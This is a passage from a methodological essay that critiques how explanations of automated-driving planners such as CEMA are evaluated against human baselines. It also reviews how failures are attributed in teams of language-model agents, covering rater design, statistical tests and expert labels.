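The main text and the appendix describe the choice of the 25 human explanations differently. The main text says they are the ones with the highest quality ratings. The appendix says they were picked at random from those that scored 4 or 5, while covering a wide range of complexity and explanatory modes. The top-rated quarter would be the hardest to match. A varied selection is easier because it deliberately includes kinds of explanation that raters tend to like less, such as counterfactual ones. The appendix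 is more detailed and probably the better guide, in which case CEMA was compared with a mixed set of competent explanations.

The appendix suggests that the researchers did the scoring themselves. If so, CEMA's developers chose the explanations it was compared with. Nothing suggests that they chose weak ones, but a team can avoid this doubt by writing down a selection rule and having outsiders apply it.

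Gyevnar and colleagues do not explain how they chose CEMA's five explanations for each scene. CEMA ranks many causes and can generate explanations for several questions about one manoeuvre, so it could have supplied more than five. If the team kept the five that read best, CEMA's explanations were selected too.

### What the raters did

The 200 raters came from the United States, spoke English as their first language and finished in a median time of under ten minutes. Each watched clips of two randomly chosen scenes and, for each scene, rated ten explanations from 1 to 5 on how well they explained the blue car's actions. Half the raters saw CEMA's explanations in bold and were told that the vehicle itself had generated them. The other half saw all the explanations in the same format.

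According to the main text, each rater judged a random sample of ten of the 30 available explanations, but the rating counts show a different design. In the lane-change scene, three explanations have 100 ratings each, while the other 27 have between 23 and 28. The total is exactly 1,000, so each of the 100 raters must have judged the same three explanations and seven of the rest. The other scenes follow the same pattern.

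The three explanations that everyone saw were almost certainly CEMA's. In all four scenes they are among the first five in the list, and CEMA supplied five. If the first five are CEMA's, its explanations have an average rating of 3.26, compared with 3.19 for the human ones. This gap of 0.07 matches the average gap in the statistical model, which supports the assumption that the first five are CEMA's.

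Showing every rater the same three CEMA explanations per scene was sensible, since a purely random draw would have left about one rater in nine with no CEMA explanation for a given scene. But those 12 explanations, out of CEMA's 20, received 85% of its ratings, so CEMA's average depends heavily on them.

Ratings varied within both sets of explanations. In the lane-change scene, average ratings ranged from 2.64 to 4.10 for CEMA's explanations and from 1.80 to 4.11 for the human ones. One human explanation of the junction scene averaged 1.54, and none of its 26 raters gave it more than a 3, although it had scored a 4 or 5 when the team selected it.

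### A difference that does not fit its p-value

Gyevnar and colleagues averaged each rater's scores by scene and by source (CEMA or people). They then fitted a mixed-effects model with the source, the use of bold, and the rater's experience of automated driving as predictors. For raters without such experience, the coefficients give these averages:

| Condition | CEMA | People | CEMA's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
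| CEMA's explanations in bold | 3.31 | 3.15 | 0.16 |
| Nothing in bold | 3.09 | 3.10 | −0.02 |

(The leads come from unrounded averages.)

In the main text, the difference for human explanations is −0.16, with a standard error of 0.08 and $p = 0.21$. These numbers are inconsistent, because a difference of about two standard errors has a $p$-value of about 0.05.

The mismatch arises because the figures come from two different tests. The model takes the bold condition as its starting point, so −0.16 is the gap in that condition only. The $p$-value tests the average gap across both conditions. Removing the bold changes the gap by 0.174, so the average includes half of that change:

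$$-0.159 + \frac{0.174}{2} = -0.072.$$

Averaging over twice as many raters reduces the standard error from 0.080 to $0.080/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.057$. The average gap is then 1.27 standard errors from zero, which gives the reported $p = 0.21$.

Another coefficient, −0.22, is the amount by which people rated CEMA's explanations lower when they were not in bold. In the main text, Gyevnar and colleagues also misread this one, taking it as the drop in ratings for the human explanations, which was only about 0.05. People rated CEMA's explanations higher than the human ones only when CEMA's were in bold, so the sentence reporting significantly higher ratings for CEMA when its explanations were *not* highlighted has the result backwards.

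The evidence that the label produced CEMA's advantage is weak. The gap changed by 0.17, with a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.40. The bold condition also combined heavier type, which draws the eye, with a note telling raters that the car was explaining itself, so the design can't separate their effects. Printing the source in ordinary type beside every explanation would isolate the effect of knowing the source.

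### "Not significantly worse" and "as good"

A difference that isn't statistically significant may mean that the two sets of explanations are equally good, or that the study was too small to tell them apart. Suppose CEMA's study had used 20 raters instead of 200, which would raise the standard error to about 0.25. If CEMA's explanations then scored 0.4 points below the human ones, the confidence interval for the difference would run from roughly −0.9 to 0.1. CEMA would not be significantly worse than people, but it might still be almost a full point worse. Counting a non-significant difference as success would therefore favour studies that collect little data.

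A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the machine. Before collecting ratings, the evaluator chooses a margin $\delta$, the largest deficit that would still be acceptable. If $d$ is the machine's lead and $SE$ its standard error, the machine passes when

$$d - 1.96 \times SE > -\delta.$$

The whole 95% interval has to lie above $-\delta$. Gyevnar and colleagues set no margin, so the margins below are illustrative. The standard error is about 0.08 in both conditions because the two groups of raters were about the same size.

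| Comparison | CEMA's lead | 95% interval | Above −0.3? | Above −0.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In bold | 0.16 | 0.00 to 0.32 | Yes | Yes |
| Not in bold | −0.02 | −0.17 to 0.14 | Yes | No |
| Average of both | 0.07 | −0.04 to 0.18 | Yes | Yes |

A margin of 0.3 is fairly lenient, since it is slightly more than explainers in HEADD lost by answering the counterfactual prompt instead of one of the others. CEMA meets it in every row. A margin of 0.1 would not support the claim that CEMA's unlabelled explanations were as good as the human ones. To show that CEMA is *better*, the interval must be entirely above zero, which is true only in the bold condition, where the lower end is barely above zero.

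The model behind these intervals allows for differences between scenes but not between raters or explanations, and it treats nearly 800 averages as independent. Ignoring differences between raters probably makes the intervals for CEMA's lead too wide, because a generous rater raises the scores of both sets of explanations and the generosity cancels out in the comparison. Ignoring differences between explanations makes the intervals too narrow if the aim is to judge CEMA in general, because they reflect how much the result might change with other raters but not with another 20 explanations from CEMA.

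The spread of the explanations' averages allows a rough correction. With every explanation weighted equally, CEMA leads by 0.06, and treating the explanations as samples gives a standard error of about 0.12. The resulting interval, about −0.18 to 0.30, still passes at a margin of 0.3 but not at 0.1. For the unlabelled explanations alone, an interval of the same width would reach down to about −0.26, close to the −0.3 limit.

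A team planning a similar study can use this spread to decide how many explanations it needs. If the two sets are truly equal, an 80% chance of passing requires a standard error of about $\delta/2.8$. With roughly 26 ratings per explanation, the team would need about 40 explanations from each source for a margin of 0.3, and nearly 400 for a margin of 0.1. Recruiting more raters for the same 20 machine explanations would not make up for having too few explanations.

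### What the two sets do not share

Even if CEMA had matched people exactly, that would not show that it explains behaviour as well as they do, because the two sets of explanations differ in more than who or what produced them.

| Difference | Human explanations | CEMA's explanations | Probably favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Four prompts, including "describe" and "describe changes" | Direct questions, such as why the car changed lanes | CEMA |
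| Length | Often a full sentence or more | Usually one short clause | People |
| Style | Varied and conversational | Uniform output of a sentence generator | Unclear |
| Typing errors | Corrected by the researchers | None | People, compared with raw answers |
| Knowledge | The clip and the destination | The planner's goal, rewards and simulated alternatives | CEMA |
| Label | Never marked | In bold for half the raters | CEMA |

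The most serious difference is probably that people and CEMA were asked different questions. Each of the four prompts supplied about a quarter of the original human answers, so many were not meant to explain why the car acted as it did. Someone asked to describe the car's actions can write a clear and relevant description that deserves a 5 on CEMA's annotation scheme. A rater asked how well the same text *explains* those actions may reasonably give it a 1. This could be why an explanation selected for its quality averaged only 1.54. The team could have avoided the problem by asking people the same questions that CEMA answered.

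CEMA's short answers put it at a disadvantage against human-written explanations. In the conversations that Gyevnar and colleagues print, its answers are as brief as "It will decrease the time to the goal." HEADD's raters preferred longer explanations with more causes, so CEMA may have kept level with people despite its brevity. The raters also judged isolated statements, which suits people who put everything into one reply. In a real conversation, a passenger could ask why the time would decrease, and CEMA can answer that too.

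The explainers and CEMA knew the blue car's destination, but the raters did not, because the team wanted to avoid influencing their judgements. CEMA often explains a manoeuvre by the time it saves, and such explanations are harder to appreciate without knowing where the car is going. Passengers usually know their destination, so the study's ratings of these explanations may be lower than passengers would give.

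An evaluator could separate content from wording by adding two sets of explanations. In one, a person would rewrite CEMA's causes in conversational English. In the other, CEMA's sentence generator would express the causes people gave. If CEMA's causes scored well in both wordings, the scores would be due to its choice of causes. If scores depended mainly on whether a person or CEMA worded the explanation, the comparison would measure style.

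### Selecting on noisy scores

Gyevnar and colleagues selected human explanations that had scored 4 or 5, then had new raters score both these and CEMA's explanations. The human explanations averaged 3.19 and CEMA's averaged 3.26. If the team had reused the old scores for the human explanations, CEMA would have looked at least 0.74 points worse than the baseline.

Part of the drop comes from the change of question. Another part is luck, since new raters won't repeat the leniency that put some explanations at the top. If the scores are roughly normal, the top quarter average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation $s$ and reliability $\rho$, reusing these scores overstates the quality of the selected explanations by about

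$$1.27 \, s \, (1-\rho).$$

For scores with a standard deviation of 1 and a reliability of 0.3, the overstatement is 0.89 points. At a reliability of 0.63, it is still 0.47 points, which is more than the difference between CEMA and people in either condition of the study.

Picking out the best explanations in the second study raises the same problem. The five highest-rated human explanations in each scene average 3.83, while all of CEMA's average 3.25 (counting each explanation equally). Adjusting the human figure for luck lowers it to about 3.7, so people's best explanations were probably better than CEMA's typical ones, by roughly 0.4 points. But this compares the top fifth of the human explanations with all of CEMA's. CEMA's highest-rated explanation in each scene, also its top fifth, averages 3.77, close to the unadjusted human figure of 3.83.

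An evaluator has to decide what the baseline represents before seeing the results. If the machine's explanations are meant to replace an ordinary person's, the baseline should be a random sample of adequate human explanations. If the claim is that the machine explains as well as a person *can*, the baseline should contain only the best human explanations, with one group of people selecting them and another rating them.

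### The effect on trust

The same study tested whether explanations increase trust in self-driving cars. All 200 people rated the nine statements about self-driving cars in general, about half before rating the explanations and half afterwards. Those who rated the statements afterwards scored 0.11 points higher on the five-point scale, with a standard error of 0.05 and $p = 0.03$.

Everyone in the second group had read a mixture of explanations, about a third of them CEMA's, and no group had read CEMA's alone, so the result doesn't show that CEMA's explanations raised trust. The effect could have come from the human explanations, or from spending several minutes thinking about why a car did something sensible.

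The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. Each person answered nine questions, but the model treats the answers as independent. Someone who thinks self-driving cars are reliable probably also feels safe relying on one. If a person's answers correlate at $r$ on average, the standard error should grow by a factor of $\sqrt{1+8r}$. With a modest $r$ of 0.2, it rises from 0.05 to about 0.08, and the interval becomes roughly −0.05 to 0.27. That interval includes zero, so the effect may be real, but these data don't establish it.

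One of the nine statements is "I am wary of self-driving cars", so agreement with it signals distrust. The researchers seem not to have reversed its scores, since it has the highest baseline in their model, as it does in the raw answers. Reversing them would slightly strengthen their result, raising the average difference from 0.11 to about 0.12, because wariness fell a little after people read explanations.

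Gyevnar and colleagues also found that people who rated CEMA's explanations higher trusted self-driving cars more, while ratings of human explanations had little relation to trust. They suggest that CEMA's explanations may therefore improve trust more effectively than those written by non-experts. However, half the participants answered the trust questions before reading any explanations, so the explanations could not have influenced their answers. People who already trust self-driving cars may rate CEMA's explanations higher for that reason. To test the suggestion, the team would need to randomly assign people to read only CEMA's explanations, only human ones, or none.

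### How other baselines change the result

CEMA's raters compared its explanations with 25 human explanations per scene. Other researchers have used a single hand-picked text, whatever explanations a public dataset contained, or the work of one expert, and their conclusions depend heavily on which baseline they chose.

*Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar et al., 2019) used Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog must get past cars and across floating logs. Sixty people explained each move aloud as they played, and the game paused after every move. The researchers trained a neural network on more than 2,000 of these explanations. Then 128 raters watched five moves, each with three explanations: one from the network, one chosen at random from the human ones, and one that three researchers had unanimously picked as the best human explanation of that move.

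The network's explanations did better than randomly chosen human explanations and worse than hand-picked ones, so whether the machine was "better than humans" depended entirely on how the researchers chose the human text. The random explanation usually came from another moment in the game, which makes it a useful minimum standard. A system that can't do better has learned to sound like a player without responding to the situation.

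Ehsan and colleagues also found that the hand-picked human explanations scored lower in one group than in the other. The two groups saw explanations from different versions of the network, and the human explanations scored lower beside the version that considered the whole screen and gave more detailed reasons. The raters saw all three explanations at once and probably judged them against one another, so a score of 3.5 has little meaning apart from the set in which it was given. To show that a new system is better than CEMA, a team has to show both systems' explanations to the same people, because an average of 3.4 from other raters can't be compared with CEMA's 3.26.

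The quality of a public dataset can matter even more. *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021) compared explanations from GPT-3, an early large language model, with ones that crowd workers had written for language puzzles. The researchers first gave GPT-3 examples they had written carefully. Raters then saw two explanations of the same answer and chose the better one or called a tie.

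| Source of the human explanations | Preferred human (%) | Tie (%) | Preferred GPT-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 7.2 | 13.9 | 78.9 |
| ECQA | 44.5 | 9.7 | 45.7 |
| e-SNLI | 49.6 | 9.7 | 40.7 |

CoS-E and ECQA both contain human-written explanations of answers to the same commonsense questions. Explanations from GPT-3, a 2020 model, easily beat those in CoS-E but tied with those in ECQA. Many CoS-E entries are ungrammatical, such as "being employed applying for job", and other researchers created ECQA partly to fix CoS-E's faults. A study that used only CoS-E as its baseline could have reported that GPT-3 explained commonsense answers far better than people.

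GPT-3's results also depended on the examples it was given. When these were the datasets' own explanations, raters preferred its text in only 34.4% of the comparisons with ECQA and 24.8% of those with e-SNLI. Even the tie with ECQA may overstate the quality of the model's explanations because, as with CEMA, the human writers had answered a different question from the one raters judged them on. ECQA's writers had to explain why the wrong answers were wrong, but raters did not judge the explanations on that and often thought they contained too much information.

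Expert explanations offer a stricter test. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated search and rescue task in which a medic treats victims and an engineer clears the rubble that may hide them. The method approximates an agent's behaviour with a decision tree, and a language model turns the branch that leads to the current action into an explanation. The researchers compared these explanations with ones written by an expert on the task, which they intended as an upper bound.

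The 29 participants, all university students, predicted an agent's next move after reading an explanation. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between the method's explanations and the expert's ($p = 0.455$), and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the two perform on par. But the test uses only the 16 pairs in which one explanation led to a correct prediction and the other did not. The $p$-value corresponds to a ten-to-six split, although they don't report which explanation did better. Even a twelve-to-four split would not have been significant. The data are compatible with either explanation being better in most of the cases where they differ, so they don't show that the two are equally good.

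Participants also judged which explanation was more helpful for understanding the next action, and they clearly preferred the expert's ($r = -0.405$, $p < 0.001$). This result rests on 74 comparisons, whereas the prediction test had little data and found no detectable difference. The results may differ because of sample size, or because liking an explanation is different from being able to use it. A larger prediction test would be needed to distinguish these possibilities.

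Guidance on human baselines from other areas of AI evaluation addresses several of these problems. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same instructions, response format and tools as the AI system. CEMA's study would not meet the recommendation on instructions. Explanation studies can't always match conditions exactly, because people can't run a planner's simulations and CEMA can't watch a video. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks evaluators to state how many people took part and to report any important differences between the human and AI tests. Evaluators of explanations can do both even when the conditions differ.

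Many evaluations have no human comparison. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, found a human comparison in 146 papers and none in 305. Others, such as *CogArena* (2026), a set of behavioural experiments for AI agents, take most of their human baselines from earlier studies. *CogArena* documents how its tasks differ from the originals. In one task, the new images are probably easier than the photographs that people saw, so an agent may appear closer to human performance than it is. The planned remedy is to collect new human data on the same platform. Anyone who reuses HEADD's explanations with different clips or a different question should likewise collect new ratings for them. They should also collect new explanations if the machine has to answer a question that HEADD's explainers were not asked.

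## Checking whether an explanation is true

High ratings don't show that an explanation is true, so researchers need another source for the correct answer. In driving, they have used simulations and experts' accounts of the scene. For teams of language-model agents, people have read the logs of failed tasks and marked what went wrong.

### Replaying the scene

CEMA finds the causes of an action by rerunning the scene many times. This approach comes from Quillien and Lucas's psychological theory that people pick causes by imagining alternatives to what happened and noticing which events correlate with the outcome. Gyevnar and colleagues turned the theory into a three-step procedure.

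1. CEMA rewinds the scene to a point before the lane change. To find a purpose, it goes back to just before the change. To find mechanistic causes, it goes back to the start of the blue car's previous action, so that what the other car did in the meantime can also vary.
2. It simulates the scene forward from that point, normally 100 times. In each run, the other vehicles follow goals and paths drawn at random from IGP2's predictions, and IGP2 chooses the blue car's manoeuvres. CEMA records whether the blue car changed lanes and how it did on each reward component, such as travel time.
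3. It compares the runs. For a purpose, it takes the average rewards in runs with the lane change and subtracts the averages in runs without it. For mechanistic causes, it describes the vehicles by yes-or-no features, such as "decelerates" or "slower than the ego vehicle", and fits a logistic regression that predicts the lane change from them. Features with larger weights rank higher as causes.

An invented count shows what the comparison measures. Suppose the other car slows down in 60 of 100 runs.

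| In the simulated run | Blue car changes lanes | Blue car stays | Share that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other car slows down | 54 | 6 | 0.90 |
| Other car doesn't slow down | 8 | 32 | 0.20 |

The difference is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70, with a 95% interval from about 0.55 to 0.85, so slowing down is strongly associated with the lane change. CEMA's regression weights are on a different scale, but with this as the only feature, its weight would also be positive.

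The count can't separate causes that always occur together. If the other car slows down only in runs where it also turns right, both features have a difference of 0.70, and the regression divides the weight between them more or less arbitrarily. To find out which one matters, an evaluator has to simulate the car slowing down without turning, for instance behind a cyclist.

Checking an explanation also means checking the order of events, even though CEMA looks at each time slice separately. If a car slows down after the blue car has started to move over, the slowdown can't have caused the move, but the planner's prediction of it could have. So CEMA's answer in one of the printed conversations, "Because vehicle 1 will be slower than us", is true only as a report of what the planner expected.

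Comparing rewards identifies the consequences of an action, but some of these are side effects rather than its purpose. A lane change, for example, also makes the car accelerate sideways. CEMA sorts the reward components by the absolute size of the difference, so it could in principle rank a large penalty first, and the order also depends on the units of each component. If the evaluator can edit the planner, a more direct test is to remove travel time from its rewards and see whether the blue car still changes lanes.

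### What the published tests cover

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA on the four scenes from the IGP2 paper. They coded the passengers' questions by hand, so the tests don't cover understanding questions in ordinary language. In all five simulated conversations, they judged that the causes CEMA gave agreed with the expert explanations. They don't report a numerical score or mention an outside judge.

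They then added vehicles to the other scenes as well as the lane change, while keeping the ego vehicle's actions the same. Two of the other scenes grew to 16 vehicles, but the small roundabout had room for only four or five (the appendix gives both numbers). CEMA still found the relevant causes.

This is a hard test because some of the 180 features in the 20-vehicle lane-change scene will correlate with the lane change by chance. Suppose the blue car changes lanes in 62 of 100 runs, as in the invented count, and there are 180 independent, irrelevant features, each present in half of the runs. The largest difference among them will typically be about 0.28. A cause with a difference of 0.70 stands out from that, but one with a difference of 0.20 would not. The result is good evidence that CEMA finds strong causes in a crowded scene and weaker evidence that it finds minor ones.

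The team tested the effect of sample size by varying the number of runs from 5 to 100 and drawing 50 samples at each size. The average weights settled quickly, with narrow confidence intervals, but those intervals appear to describe the average of 50 samples. A passenger's explanation would rest on a single sample, which varies about seven times as much ($\sqrt{50} \approx 7$). In the invented count, using ten runs instead of 100 would widen the interval to almost half a point either way.

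They also tested CEMA with worse predictions of what other drivers would do. If a vehicle has $d$ possible paths and IGP2 gives path $i$ the probability $\theta_i$, the simulation uses

$$\phi_i = \frac{\theta_i + \alpha}{1 + d\alpha}.$$

Raising $\alpha$ makes the paths more equally likely. The usual $\alpha$ of 0.1 changes probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 to 0.77, 0.14 and 0.09. At the largest value tested, 31.62, all three are close to a third. The weights of the causes hardly changed.

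Some of this stability comes from the measure. If the other car slows down in 30 runs instead of 60, the blue car may still respond in the same share of those runs, so the difference can stay at 0.70. The test shows that CEMA tolerates wrong probabilities for other drivers' behaviour, but not what would happen if the simulator were wrong about how the ego vehicle responds.

### When the simulator contains the planner

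In these tests, the simulator could hardly be wrong about the ego vehicle, because IGP2 both planned the vehicle's actions and simulated them. This helps answer the question "Why did this planner choose the left lane?", because the simulated vehicle selects actions in the same way as the original, which an independent model could not guarantee.

An explanation that makes a claim about the road can be wrong if the simulation behind it is wrong. In the junction scene, a passenger asks whether driving on without stopping could have led to a collision, and CEMA replies, "A collision would not have occurred." This means that no collision occurred in simulation when the other drivers behaved in ways that IGP2 considered possible. If IGP2 wrongly infers that a stopped car is waiting to turn, the simulation can contain the same mistake, and CEMA will present it to the passenger as fact.

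The two kinds of claim therefore need different checks. The planner's own simulator is the right tool for testing why the planner acted. To test what would have happened on the road, the evaluator needs recorded traffic or a simulator whose drivers don't come from IGP2.

Using the same simulator to compare explanation methods also favours CEMA, because CEMA's answers come directly from it. A fairer check would use a planner with a planted rule, such as "change lanes only if the car ahead has been slower for two seconds". The evaluator would know the rule, but the developers of the explanation methods would not, and the check would be whether each method finds it. An artificial rule may be easier to find than a real planner's mixture of rewards, so success would be a minimum requirement.

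### Expert accounts and actions with several causes

Gyevnar and colleagues took their expert explanations from the paper that introduced IGP2. These explanations are older than CEMA, so nobody wrote them to fit its output. But they were meant to show how IGP2 infers other drivers' goals, and each is only a few sentences long, so they emphasise that inference and leave out much else that was true.

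In the scene with the queue of cars, the expert account says that the ego vehicle joins the road early because another driver stops to let it in. CEMA ranked that driver's stopping as the most relevant cause, but it also found that the car at the head of the queue was standing still, which the expert account does not mention. Gyevnar and colleagues accepted this as a further cause because the other driver could not have left a gap for long if the queue had been moving. They were probably right, but a scorer who had only the expert's text would have had no basis for giving CEMA credit for it.

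Checking an explanation is harder when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. Suppose the blue car changes lanes whenever the car ahead would delay it or leave it too little room, and this time both are true. The blue car would still have changed lanes if either cause were absent, so a test that removes one cause at a time will show no effect from either. If an expert mentions only the delay and a passenger mentions only the lack of room, both explanations are true, but an evaluator who treats the expert's text as the full answer will mark the passenger wrong.

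The expert account of the lane change gives delay as the only reason. GPT-3.5 instead gave collision avoidance, which the CEMA team accepted. That answer would also have been marked wrong if explanations had to agree strictly with the expert account.

Simulation handles such cases better because it varies both causes, but the result depends on how often each one occurs. If delay and lack of room each occur independently in half the runs, both have a difference of 0.5. If delay occurs in 90% of runs and lack of room in 50%, the difference for delay is still 0.5, but the difference for lack of room falls to 0.1 because the car nearly always has another reason to move. In a scene like this, CEMA's ranking could change with the predictions, even though it was stable in the published tests.

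A better reference would be a list of causes. Several experts could write their accounts separately, and the evaluator could then use simulation to test each cause they name. The scorer would mark every claim in an explanation as supported, contradicted or not covered by the list. The evaluator would need to investigate claims that aren't covered before counting them as errors.

The scoring also has to penalise false claims, or an explainer could do well by listing every reason it can think of. GPT-3.5's answers to the queue scene show the risk. It first suggested an obstruction on the road. The researchers replied that there was none and that the other car could have blocked the way but hadn't. GPT-3.5 then suggested that the driver had stopped out of courtesy, or perhaps because the blue car had right of way. The researchers counted the cause as correctly identified, although their hint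 had supplied much of the answer. Every explainer should get the same information and number of attempts.

### Labels for failed agent teams

Language-model agents often work in teams, with one searching the web, another running code and a third coordinating them. When a team gives a wrong answer, its developers need to know which agent went wrong and when. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs from 127 teams. Each run is labelled with the responsible agent, the decisive step and a reason in plain language.

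Three experts on AI agents divided the logs between them. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and the three discussed these cases until they agreed. Each expert then checked another's work. The labelling took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log, partly because the experts had to visit websites to find out whether an agent had overlooked information or the page didn't contain it.

This procedure probably caught many mistakes, but it doesn't show how much independent experts would agree, because only one person labelled each log at first and the rest of the process was designed to produce consensus.

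Zhang and colleagues define a decisive error by the same kind of counterfactual that CEMA simulates. Let $C(\tau)$ be the set of mistakes in run $\tau$ whose correction would turn failure into success, where $(i,t)$ means a mistake by agent $i$ at step $t$. The label is the earliest one:

$$(i^*, t^*) = \arg\min_{(i,t) \in C(\tau)} t.$$

The definition assumes that after the correction, later actions are corrected too. Taken literally, this can pick out the wrong step. Suppose one agent makes a harmless slip at step 3 and another makes a fatal error at step 9. Correcting step 3 and everything after it also repairs step 9, so the formula selects step 3. The experts were looking for the most serious mistake and would probably have chosen step 9. They also reached their judgements by reading and discussion, so they only imagined that a correction would lead to success.

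MAST, another resource from 2025, records which of 14 types of failure occurred in a run, such as an agent ignoring another's input, but not the step at which the failure occurred. Three annotators who independently labelled 15 logs reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. That is high, but 15 logs is a small sample, and it may be easier to agree on the type of failure than on the step.

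*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether experts agree on which steps contribute to a failure. For its dataset, MP-Bench, three experienced engineers independently reviewed all 289 logs. They marked every step they thought contributed to the failure, gave a reason and wrote down what the agent should have done. Of the steps that at least one engineer marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. These figures imply that when one engineer marked a step, there was about a 48% chance that another given engineer had marked it too.

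In and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different views of the right strategy. One expert may think an agent should have searched the web first, while another thinks it was fine to start with code. This explanation is plausible, and the disagreement resembles the case of an action with several causes. But some of the disagreement could arise because experts missed steps in logs that take half an hour to read. Showing each expert the steps that the others marked, with their reasons, would help to distinguish the two, because experts could then say if they had missed a step.

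Agreement looks much better in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), but the measure is lenient. Its benchmark contains 486 failed runs with three annotators each, and at least two of them agreed on the critical error in 98.2% of customer-service runs and 91.9% of longer programming runs. If each annotator independently finds the main answer with the same probability and wrong answers never coincide, any two annotators would agree on about 85% and 68% of these runs, respectively. The benchmark also has no majority label for the runs on which all three disagreed, which are likely to be the hardest.

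Another option is to cause the failure deliberately. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro as a set of 12,326 failed runs made from successful ones. Its developers inserted an error at a chosen step and kept the run only if the team then failed, so they know the agent, the step and the type of error without asking anyone. But *DeFA* (2026) notes that some of these runs have more than one acceptable answer.

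Inserted errors have two weaknesses. Language models behave partly at random, so a team may fail after the insertion for some other reason. If it fails in 60% of runs with the error and would have failed in 20% without it, up to a third of the failures might have happened anyway. Repeating the run from the same step without the error would show how often the team fails anyway. Inserted errors may also differ from natural ones. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026), which inserts errors at random steps, reports that the decisive errors in Who&When tend to come early, while in *TRAJDEBUG*'s benchmark they often come in the middle or late. A method trained on one distribution could learn the usual position of errors instead of how to recognise them.

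All these labels also assume that an agent was at fault. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) examined 100 failed runs of tool-using agents and dropped 12 because the agent's behaviour hadn't caused the failure. A labelling form should let annotators answer that no agent was at fault, since otherwise they will blame one even when none was.

### How well models reproduce the labels

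Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the logs in Who&When and compared its answers with the experts' labels. In separate tests, the model read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found an error, or repeatedly split the log in two and picked the half with the error. The table averages the results from tests where the model was given the task's correct answer and tests where it wasn't.

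| Method | Agent, short logs (%) | Agent, longer logs (%) | Step, short logs (%) | Step, longer logs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| Whole log at once | 52.7 | 54.3 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| Step by step | 30.6 | 33.6 | 20.4 | 7.9 |
| Repeated halving | 37.1 | 44.0 | 20.3 | 6.9 |

The short logs have at most ten steps and come from automatically generated teams. The longer ones come from Magentic-One, a team designed by hand, and have up to 130 steps.

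GPT-4o was much better than chance at naming the agent, but only slightly better than chance at finding the step in short logs. In the longest logs, step accuracy was close to zero with every method. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, didn't solve the problem either.

Researchers sometimes relax the scoring by accepting an answer within a few steps of the label. This also makes a random guess more likely to count as correct, so a relaxed score needs its own chance level for comparison. On the longer logs, reading everything at once put 43.1% of answers within five steps of the label. That window covers up to 11 steps, and a random guess has a 4.2% chance of hitting any one of them. Guessing could therefore succeed in up to 46% of cases, though less often when the error is near the start or end of a log.

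According to In and colleagues, models seemed to perform so poorly mainly because each benchmark accepted only one answer. They ran newer models three times on each MP-Bench log, ranked the steps by how many runs flagged them, and compared this ranking with the experts'. Their measure, nDCG@5, gives more weight to higher places and equals 1 for the best possible top five. On short logs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.78, against 0.31 for random rankings. On longer logs, they scored 0.44 and 0.37, against 0.13 for random rankings.

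These models find many of the steps that experts mark, though the longer logs remain difficult even when several answers count as correct. The results don't show how much of the earlier failure came from the benchmark, because the models and the measure changed along with the labels. Scoring the same answers against one expert's labels and then against all three experts' labels would isolate the effect of the labels.

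Models agree more closely with people when classifying types of failure. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports that an automatic judge using MAST's categories gave the same main label as a manual check in 87.5% of 40 runs, and cites 94% accuracy for MAST's own automatic annotator. With only 40 runs, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 95%. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), models that read whole debates sometimes identified broad categories of failure but struggled to link a failure to a particular turn or to tell whether a later reply had repaired it.

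The models scored in Who&When and MP-Bench were no longer new by late 2026, so current ones may do better. A model's judgments can be useful in aggregate before they are reliable enough to trust on a single log. In Who&When's longer logs, every method using GPT-4o correctly identified the web-browsing agent as responsible for the most failures overall, which may be enough for a developer deciding what to improve first.

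### From a short clip to a long log

A rater can watch a 10-second clip twice and remember all of it, but a log of 100 steps is too long to keep in mind, and a reader who skims it may miss the cause of the behaviour. An evaluator should therefore ask annotators to mark the passages that support their answer, and report agreement separately for short and long logs.

Agents in these teams act one at a time, whereas vehicles at a junction all move at once, so it makes sense to ask for a single step in a log. Unlike a video of a junction, the log also contains the agents' messages, which often give reasons for what they do. These reasons aren't proof of what led to an action, though an annotator may be tempted to copy them.

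Logs can still leave out what an agent knew. It would be unfair to blame the coordinator for missing a detail on a web page if it received only a summary of that page, or to explain a car's action by an object hidden from it. TraceElephant, the benchmark introduced in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), addresses this by including the context each agent saw at each step, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026).

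These datasets also contain only failures, and the task is to identify who is to blame, whereas a driving explanation usually concerns why a car did something sensible. Naming the right agent and step doesn't explain why the agent made the mistake. The written reasons in Who&When and MP-Bench come closer to an explanation, so an evaluator interested in explanations should score those too.

The best way to check a disputed label is to test the log the way CEMA tests a scene. The evaluator restarts the team from the step in question many times with the original action and many times with a corrected one. A single success after the correction is weak evidence if the team would have succeeded in 30% of attempts anyway. If the team succeeds in 16 of 20 attempts with the correction and 6 of 20 without it, the difference is 0.50, with a 95% interval from about 0.23 to 0.77, which is good evidence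 that the step mattered.

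## Testing whether an explanation helps people

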